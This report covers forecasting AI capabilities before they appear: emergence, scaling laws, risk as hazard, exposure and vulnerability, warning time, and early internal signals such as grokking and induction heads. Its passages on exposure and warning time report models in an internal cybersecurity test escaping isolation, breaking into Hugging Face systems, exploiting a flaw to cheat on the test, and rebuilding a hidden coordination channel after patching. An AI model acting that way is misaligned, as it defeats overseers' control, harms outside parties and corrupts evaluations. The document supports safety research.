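# Limiting risk from AI models whose capabilities are unknown, and detecting new capabilities before they are exploited

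## Unknown capabilities, exposure and warning time

Companies that build large AI models discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and some of those abilities are dangerous. For example, a model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding flaws that an attacker could exploit. Researchers and developers have responded by forecasting what the next model will be able to do, testing for dangerous abilities, and limiting who may use a model while its developer is still unsure what it can do. This work draws on machine learning, safety engineering and disaster planning.

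The uncertainty begins with the way developers make these models. A language model is a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds it text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The algorithm repeats this across an enormous collection of text. The quantity that it drives down is the loss:

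$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is an average over the whole text, so a model could learn to add numbers or spot a flaw in a web browser while the loss barely changed.

Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a checking program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer picks the tasks, often in mathematics or coding, and so has a better idea of what will improve. But the score only shows whether an attempt succeeded, not what general skills the model acquired or where else they will work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl and colleagues, says that training objectives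 often capture only part of what developers intend, and that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge.

Forecasting does not close the gap, because a model's abilities follow its loss only partly in a regular way, so developers train first and test afterwards. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that share the same training data and reach the same loss have similar abilities, but the curve that links loss to ability varies wildly from task to task and does not always rise. Abilities also depend partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that models of the same size with different random starting weights can split into some that solve a task reliably and others that fail at it entirely. A position paper, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), argues that a science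 of AI would progress by becoming able to predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene in training, and design the training. Prediction is the least demanding of the three, and the paper judges progress across all of them to be "real but uneven", with work in some areas barely begun.

### What the tests look for

From here on, "capability" means what a model can do when a competent person prompts it, gives it tools and, where relevant, trains it further, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. A test shows what the model did on one occasion for one set of testers, and a more skilful or patient user may get more out of the same weights. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the model's best performance, using methods such as better prompts, added software tools, more computing time per question and fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. The elicitation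 gap is the difference between what a test measured and what a determined user could later obtain.

Many tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way so that people can compare models. Developers can run them on the finished model or on a checkpoint, a version saved during training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, notes that testers may learn little from running a benchmark on a model that has not yet been fine-tuned, such as an early checkpoint.

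Safeguards are measures that block, detect or limit harmful use of a model, or protect its weights from theft. Many developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but testers can mistake a refusal for an inability. Some developers therefore keep versions with weaker refusals solely for testing, reasoning that even attackers with few resources can often get past the public version's refusals.

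The safeguards hardly constrain open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines these as models whose parameters anyone can download from the internet, and adds that users can modify them without restriction. If testers discover a dangerous capability a month after release, they can warn people, but the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

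### Three meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI often call surprising abilities "emergent", a word they use in at least three senses. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, trace two of them through the research literature. In the better-known sense, an ability is emergent if it is absent in small models and appears abruptly in larger ones. In their example, from the early 2020s, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Researchers disagree about how much such jumps depend on the scoring method. Other studies, including some on analogical and legal reasoning, call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it.

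The third meaning of "emergent" depends on what an observer can predict. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities as those that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

Something can be emergent in one of these senses but not the other. Researchers trained a small network, OthelloGPT, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and then found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. The representation was emergent in the second sense, because nobody had trained the network to form one, but not in the first, because the finding involved no comparison between smaller and larger models. Conversely, a company that trains successive models on hacking exercises might see the score jump at a certain model size. That skill would be emergent only in the first sense,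 because the company had set out to teach it.

An ability that appears abruptly is hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. A developer who reasons from the list of training tasks will miss an ability that was not a training target. An unexpected ability may go untested because nobody thought to write a test for it.

Krakauer and colleagues object to all this loose usage. In physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised in such a way that a much simpler description now predicts its behaviour. An engineer can work with the pressure and flow of a fluid and ignore the individual molecules. They list five conditions, some of which should hold before anyone uses the word:

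- a new organisation that arises as components are added;
- a rapid change of phase, as when water freezes;
- compressed internal representations that the system puts to use;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- the transfer of abilities from one task to another.

A jump in a test score does not establish any of these, because the evidence has to come from inside the network. Claims of the first two kinds also assume that the ability is new and general, does not depend on memorised examples, is absent from simpler models, and could not have been predicted from the data and the model's size. They write that "none of these assumptions has been conclusively verified." Even OthelloGPT is doubtful by this standard. A later study described its board representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

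The objection is persuasive as a point about scientific language, and part of it matters for safety. If a model passes a hacking test by recalling published solutions, the test overstates the threat to new targets. But an ability can be dangerous without being emergent in the strict sense. Krakauer and colleagues observe that a program missing one last component fails until the component is added and then suddenly works, and they decline to call this emergence. A developer who worries about misuse still has to prepare for that jump.

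### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

How much harm a capability does depends on more than the model. Disaster planners have long made this separation. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), the official definition of the United Nations disaster-reduction office, treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, where capacity covers the means to manage and recover. Hendrycks and Mazeika brought a version of the scheme into AI safety in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022):

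$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The multiplication sign only means that the terms interact, not that they should be given numerical values. In the example given, the owner of a chemical plant that might leak can reduce the risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving the workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

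For an AI model, the hazard is the dangerous capability. Exposure is the capability's opportunity to cause harm, which depends on who can use the model, how often, with which tools, for how long, and whether the developer can withdraw access. Here "exposure" describes the reach of the hazard itself, whereas PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* uses the word for the people, housing and other assets in a hazard-prone area. Vulnerability includes anything that makes harm easier to cause once somebody tries, such as unpatched software or laboratories that sell genetic material without checking the buyer.

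The practical barriers to using a capability can be high. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work, which still required materials and practical skill. The result may be different with later models.

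A developer controls exposure more directly than hazard or vulnerability, because it decides who gets an account, what tools the model may operate and when to switch it off. It has less control over the hazard. It chooses whether to train a model and on what data, and filtering the data can keep out some dangerous knowledge, but it does not choose the full set of abilities that result. Vulnerability depends mostly on other people, though a developer can help by giving defenders early access.

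This matters most when the hazard is unknown. A developer that cannot say how capable a model is can still reduce the opportunities for misuse, which helps whatever the model's capabilities turn out to be. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and give less systematic attention to tools, access and the setting in which people use a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does include measures to block access, but uses capability tests to decide whether they are necessary. If the tests find that the model lacks an ability, the developer needs no safeguards against its misuse, so a test that misses an ability leaves access to it unprotected.

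Exposure also starts before release. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models used a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models had no outside users, but they had tools, computing time and a network that was less isolated than OpenAI believed.

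### Five events and the warning time

The history of a dangerous capability can be set out as five events:

1. The capability forms: some version of the model, possibly an early checkpoint, has it.
2. It becomes measurable: a test that somebody could practically run would show it.
3. The developer detects it.
4. It becomes accessible to outsiders: hostile users can reach the model and know enough to get the ability out of it.
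5. Somebody exploits it.

The first three come in that order. The fourth can fall anywhere after the first, and nothing forces it to wait for the third. Warning time is the interval between detection and access:

$$W = t_{\text{access}} - t_{\text{detection}}$$

Suppose a developer finds on day 40 that its new model can break into corporate networks, and plans to release it on day 60. If attackers could use the ability from the first day of release, the warning time is 20 days. Now suppose the tests miss the ability, the developer releases the model on day 60, and it learns of the ability from a customer's report on day 90. The warning time is minus 30 days, because attackers could have used the ability for 30 days before the developer knew about it. Theft of the weights during training can have the same effect without a release. Warning time is measured to the day attackers gain access,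 even if no attack follows, because the date of the first attack depends on the attackers and may never be known.

Access in this sense can come months after public release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users keep inventing better prompts and tools, so they may later be able to use an ability that they couldn't use at launch. During those months the sign of $W$ is undetermined, because it depends on whether the developer or an attacker finds the right technique first.

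The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons on automated benchmarks take days, and that closer tests of a model near a level of concern take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results look worrying. It advises testing earlier and more thoroughly when a model makes a large advance. Such advances still occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores.

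The Hugging Face break-in does not fit the sequence neatly, because the harm came without any hostile user and so the fourth event never took place. There had been signs, but detection gives a developer time to respond only if the developer recognises what it has detected. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the break-in. OpenAI noticed after an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the models had rebuilt their channel of communication.

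### Dangers on the list and off it

Detecting a capability also requires someone to be looking for it. Company safety frameworks name certain capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to build biological or chemical weapons. For these, the open question is how capable the model is. Experts can describe the steps that lead to the harm, write test tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and set a score at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The result may be wrong, but the developer knows what it is trying to measure.

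A hazard that nobody has listed has no test tasks and no risk score. One company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives each hazard a risk score between 1 and 64, but neither careful scoring nor more questions in the existing tests will produce a score for a hazard missing from the list. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) accepts that no one can enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm. It proposes a structured search that divides a system's characteristics into broad aspects and works down from those to individual hazards. Such a search can expose neglected areas, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

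Established benchmarks can miss new kinds of ability. When a model first learns to operate a computer, for example, its scores may be no higher than its predecessor's, or even lower. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that subject experts then judge whether the new ability removes an obstacle to some serious harm, regardless of the scores. This depends on testers noticing the ability. If they do not, a user may be the first to find it, and the only protection then will be whatever access limits the developer already had in place.

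## Why abilities can appear suddenly, and how well smaller models predict them

A developer could prepare for a dangerous ability much earlier if it could predict the ability before training the model. The natural way to try is to train several small, cheap models, record how they improve with size, and extend the curve. For the loss this works well. Researchers have found that it falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of scale, along a curve known as a scaling law:

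$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, and $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly random. Researchers fit $N_0$ and $\alpha$ to the small models. Similar curves link the loss to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Abilities have proved much harder to extrapolate than loss.

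### Jumps and the choice of score

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did far better. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on their list. Arithmetic is one of them. Scores rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations of training compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 models and at about $10^{23}$ for Google's LaMDA models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did well above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

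Scaling up a model can overcome a failure that experts had plausibly blamed on its design. The largest GPT-3 model failed a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design as GPT-3, and it scored above chance.

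*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, offered another explanation for the jumps. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Many of the tests gave credit only for a perfect answer, so a model that got four digits of a sum right and one wrong scored the same as a model that wrote nonsense. When the researchers scored addition by how much of the digit sequence was correct, the models improved gradually with size, according to Quanta Magazine.

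Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of the tasks with jumps, the probability models gave to the correct answer rose even while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the jumps, because they also found them on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that could be partly right.

### Fifty correct steps in a row

A little arithmetic shows how a gradual improvement can look like a jump. Suppose a task takes $k$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the attempt. The chance of completing the task is then

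$$P(\text{success}) = p^k$$

For a task of 50 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |

The accuracy per step rises by a tenth, while the chance of success rises more than a hundredfold. A plot of only the last column would look like a sudden new ability, even though the first column shows steady progress.

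If $p$ improves smoothly, a developer can in principle measure it in small models, extend the curve and calculate when the whole task will become feasible, which is better than waiting for a jump. But the jump can still be harmful, because the damage depends on success at the whole task, shown in the last column of the table. An intruder who completes 45 of the 50 steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical and policy settings, the score people care about may be all-or-nothing by nature.

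The forecast also has to be very accurate. If a developer expects 0.97 accuracy per step and the model reaches 0.99, the developer will expect a 22% success rate on the whole task, but the actual rate will be 61%. The formula also simplifies real tasks. Some steps are harder than others, and a model that can notice and repair its own mistakes will do better than $p^k$.

Scoring explains many of the jumps on the original list, but not all of them. Snell and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and presents them as evidence of a genuine reorganisation. The result shows that such breaks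 can happen, but because the models were small, it doesn't show how often they occur in large systems. Developers should still expect some jumps that no change of score will smooth out.

### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for a better predictor of task scores than model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. When they plotted scores against pre-training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss.

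On eight of the task sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the mathematics test GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. MMLU and C-Eval showed the same pattern when performance was measured with continuous scores. One of these, the Brier score, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. It improved before the threshold, but until then it was no better than giving all four options equal probability.

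A known threshold turns the scaling law into a forecast. If an ability appears at loss $\eta$, then, for a fixed amount of training data, it should appear once the number of parameters reaches

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The developer uses the loss curve from small models and the loss threshold for the task to estimate the model size at which the ability should start to show. But researchers learn the threshold only by watching some model cross it, so the developer can use this method only for abilities that another model has already acquired.

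Later work supports this finding. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that small networks of different sizes learned to recall and continue sequences at about the same loss, although in one comparison the smallest network did so at a slightly higher loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, the link between loss and ability for models with the same training data also holds across different architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens.

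Developers change their training data between models, which makes the models' losses no longer comparable. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on one shared public text, but the choice of text can reverse a comparison. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a question-answering test, RedPajama seemed to give better results for a given loss when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

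### Measuring tiny success rates

A small model that scores zero on a test may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, built a forecasting method on such rare successes, which they call PassUntil. The model attempts each problem again and again until it has succeeded once or twice, or until it has used up a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives an estimate of its success rate, even where an ordinary test would record a zero. The researchers then fit a curve to the success rates of models of increasing size:

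$$P(N) \approx \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

On a suitable logarithmic scale, this is a straight line that they can extend to a larger model. They fit a separate line for each problem, because performance improves at different rates on easy and hard problems, and average the results. For problems that the small models almost never solve, they use the loss on the correct answer instead.

They tested the method by training two series of models, fitting the curves to the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicting the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the first series and measured 5.990%. For the second series they predicted 4.40% and measured 4.28%. Their forecast was within 2% of the true value on a test about dates, but about a fifth too high on a test that asks for the name of a film described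 in emoji. They forecast over a short range, since they increased the training data in step with model size and the largest model therefore used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

The curve also clarifies the 50-step example. If every step follows it with the same exponent $\alpha$, then so does the whole task:

$$p^k \approx \exp(-kcN^{-\alpha})$$

Models become able to do long tasks later than short ones, but their progress on long tasks is no less regular. Hu and colleagues proved that if a task's steps improve at different rates, the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole task, and a straight-line forecast overestimates that performance. For a developer worried about danger, overestimating a model's abilities is safer than underestimating them.

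Hu and colleagues also found that improvement accelerated as models grew on five of eight tasks built around unusual patterns, so a straight line drawn from the small models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three tasks, the smallest models produced no successes to measure. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one which improves faster takes over at larger sizes. A curve based on this idea fits the data, but they did not use it to predict a larger model's performance, and they call their test of the explanation superficial.

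The method needs an automatic way to check answers, and it does not work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses outnumber the rare real successes. Each attempt must also be cheap. Sampling 100,000 short programs is practical, but sampling that many attempts at an intrusion lasting several hours would be extremely expensive.

### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tackled the case in which every existing model performs at chance. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. Their method has four steps:

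1. Take checkpoints of a small model, all of which fail the task when a user simply shows them a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on the task several times, with different amounts of data, and record the scores.
3. Estimate the loss $E$ at which scores begin to rise, as a function of the amount of data $D$.
4. Extend that function down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary user should begin to see the ability.

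For steps 2 to 4 they use a pair of equations, in which $L$ is the checkpoint's loss and the researchers fit $A$, $B$, $b$, $a$ and $C$ to the data:

$$\text{Score} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = b\,(\log D)^{a} + C$$

The first describes a flat line that bends upwards at $E$. The second describes how the bend moves as the amount of data changes.

They fitted the equations to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 units of loss of the actual one. They then discarded the later checkpoints to test how early the method would work. On MMLU and GSM8K, it forecast the bend successfully from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it (4.3 and 3.9 times less). On a grammar test and CommonsenseQA, it required models with about half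 the compute needed to reach the bend (2.3 and 1.9 times less).

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, almost never solved the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. The researchers predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept training larger models on the same data.

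This is the most direct answer to the claim that nobody can predict a jump from models that show no sign of it, but the method works only over a short range. A developer planning a model with ten times the compute of its last one would be beyond the range of even the best of these forecasts. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold range with the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on tasks that smaller models could already partly do. A jump was also known to happen on all four of their benchmarks, so the experiments do not show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. And they warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools, because such tasks combine many skills.

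The fine-tuning results are useful even without the forecast. If a model can do something dangerous after training on a few hundred examples, it already has the capability as defined here, and anyone who can download its weights can bring it out.

### Observational scaling laws

Fitting a scaling law usually means training a family of models, which is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used benchmark scores from 77 existing public models in 21 families. Three underlying quantities explained about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% by itself. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming.

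They then linked these quantities to compute on one side and to harder tasks on the other:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

In the first equation, $S_m$ is a model's position on the three underlying scales and $C_m$ is its training compute. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The second equation uses an S-shaped curve to convert the position into an error rate $E_m$ on the harder task. Its constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for all families.

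To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would perform. Performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent followed smooth S-curves, and the forecasts were much better than those based on compute alone. With the same method, weaker models' scores also predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents. Ruan and colleagues published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters. They report that the forecasts on the emergent tasks held up.

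Publishing the forecasts beforehand makes this stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. The agent result is weaker because it depends on only a few held-out models. Most of the forecasts start from a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer that wants a forecast before training a model must estimate those scores from its own earlier models. The developer also needs a test of the dangerous ability on which at least some existing models do slightly better than chance.

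*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) develops the approach by estimating the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute, whereas earlier work estimated the average. Estimating the best performance is more useful for safety because a developer needs to know how capable its next model could be.

### Why many forecasts fail

The tests above cover few tasks, and broader surveys are less encouraging. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported regular scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth, predictable way that the usual method assumes. Scores on the others got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, scattered widely, or jumped. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA gave a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's,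 which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict is the way they are calculated. The study covered five families of models and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On one set of science questions, this probability rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when only the answers on offer were considered, and converting the result to right or wrong weakened the link with compute further.

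Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.6. To forecast the score, a developer must predict how the model will distribute probability among the wrong options on each question, because shifts in that distribution do not cancel out in the average.

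The finding qualifies Schaeffer's argument from a year earlier. A continuous score can show gradual improvement where another score shows a sudden jump, but the gradual trend may still be hard to extrapolate. The Brier score, for example, is continuous, but it was hardly more predictable than the other scores that depend on the wrong answers.

The recent evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without going through the loss, and reports that accuracy scales predictably. This conflicts less than it appears to with the result from Lourie and colleagues, because they counted a task as predictable only if it followed a straight line after a simple transformation. Even a clean S-curve counted as irregular, and they allow that better techniques may solve the problem.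 *Small-Scale Experiments*, published in August 2026, still describes the results of such forecasting as mixed and says that choosing metrics carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

Other researchers are looking for better early measurements. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes rBridge, a recent method that uses a leading model's written reasoning to weight a small model's loss, so that the loss reflects the target task more closely. The method may help a developer choose between training datasets. However, it requires a model that can already reason through the task, so it is less useful for an ability that no model has yet.

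Before using a forecast to make a safety decision, a developer has to show that it works for the specific task and training method. Hacking ability may not scale predictably even if scores on general-knowledge tests do.

### Reinforcement learning and test-time computation

Nearly all these methods use pre-training compute or loss to measure how advanced a model is. That made sense when pre-training accounted for most of a model's ability. Now two models with the same pre-training loss can go through very different amounts of reinforcement learning, and a forecast based on pre-training will give both the same score. In the 50-step example, reinforcement learning that raised accuracy per step from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise the success rate from 8% to 61% with no change in pre-training.

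*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether methods calibrated on earlier models could estimate the abilities of newer ones. One method, which compares models in pairs, underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models that appeared in the first half of 2025. Yet it generally worked well for models stronger than any it had been calibrated on. This suggests that the error came from a change in the kind of model, and that extending the old trend more carefully would not have corrected it.

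Researchers have begun to work out scaling laws for reinforcement learning itself. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Performance followed an S-curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives in this form:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

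$R_0$ is the score at the start, $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. With a stable training recipe, the researchers could fit the curve to smaller runs and correctly predict the result of a run that used 100,000 processor-hours. But different recipes had different ceilings, so a curve fitted to last year's recipe may be of little use for predicting results from this year's.

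The ceiling is also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, beyond the reach of most groups' budgets. The paper compares the S-curve with a simpler formula in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute. Both fit the existing data almost perfectly, and their extrapolations to as much as twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. Developers need reliable forecasts more for coding than for mathematics, because coding is closer to the skills that worry security experts.

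Forecasting across model sizes has had some success too. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics, and the prediction was close. But this forecast also covered only the subject that the training targeted. To learn how much training on programming exercises will improve a model's ability to break into computers, a developer needs to measure that ability separately.

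Computation used after training is another source of error in forecasts. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best result. If a model completes the 50-step task 8% of the time, ten independent attempts give it about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can therefore succeed much more often than the model's single-attempt score suggests. The developer's forecast does not account for how much computation the attacker can use.

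Some of these gains are predictable. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to models' mathematics scores when the models used no special technique, when they wrote out their reasoning, and when they took a majority vote over several answers. From weak models' scores, they predicted fairly accurately how much the techniques would help stronger models. Developers can do the same for any technique they already know about, but not for those that users invent later.

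## Early signals inside a training run

The forecasts described so far rely on models that are already trained. During a new run, the developer can also examine checkpoints and measure changes inside the network. This could give earlier notice than testing the model's answers, because parts of the internal mechanisms needed for a task may form before the answers improve. Researchers use the term "precursor" for a measurable change that comes before an ability.

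### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. The researchers trained the network on half the entries and tested it on the rest. Within 1,000 steps (updates of its weights), it got nearly all the training entries right. It made very little progress on the other half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those entries right. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

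Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and then took the finished network apart. It had learned to place each number on a circle, which turns addition into rotation. For inputs $a$ and $b$, it gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of approximately

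$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The network used five values of $k$, weighted by the constants $\alpha_k$. Every cosine peaks when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. For 100 + 20, all five cosines peak at $c = 7$, because 120 − 113 = 7, and at other values they partly cancel.

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much of this circuit existed in earlier versions of the network. In one measurement they removed everything except the five frequencies from the network's output, and in another they removed only those five. Training had three phases. The network memorised answers until epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The rotation circuit grew between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on both training and unseen examples stayed flat. Then weight decay, a part of the training algorithm that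 shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen examples suddenly improved.

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs with no outward sign. But the researchers had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to look for, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Grokking experiments also use tiny datasets that the network sees thousands of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to large-scale pre-training.

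### Induction heads

Language models provide a more realistic example. They contain many attention heads, components that decide, for each token, which earlier tokens to draw information from. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together copy patterns from earlier in a text. Suppose a story has a character called Zorvath, and the model reads the name as two tokens, "Zor" and "vath". The pair works like this:

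1. At the first mention, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "vath" now holds the information that "Zor" came just before.
2. When "Zor" appears again, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that follows an earlier "Zor", and finds "vath".
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "vath".

The mechanism works even for a name that never occurred in the training data.

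Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, a difference that grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The overall loss curve also showed a small bump, though most new skills don't visibly change it.

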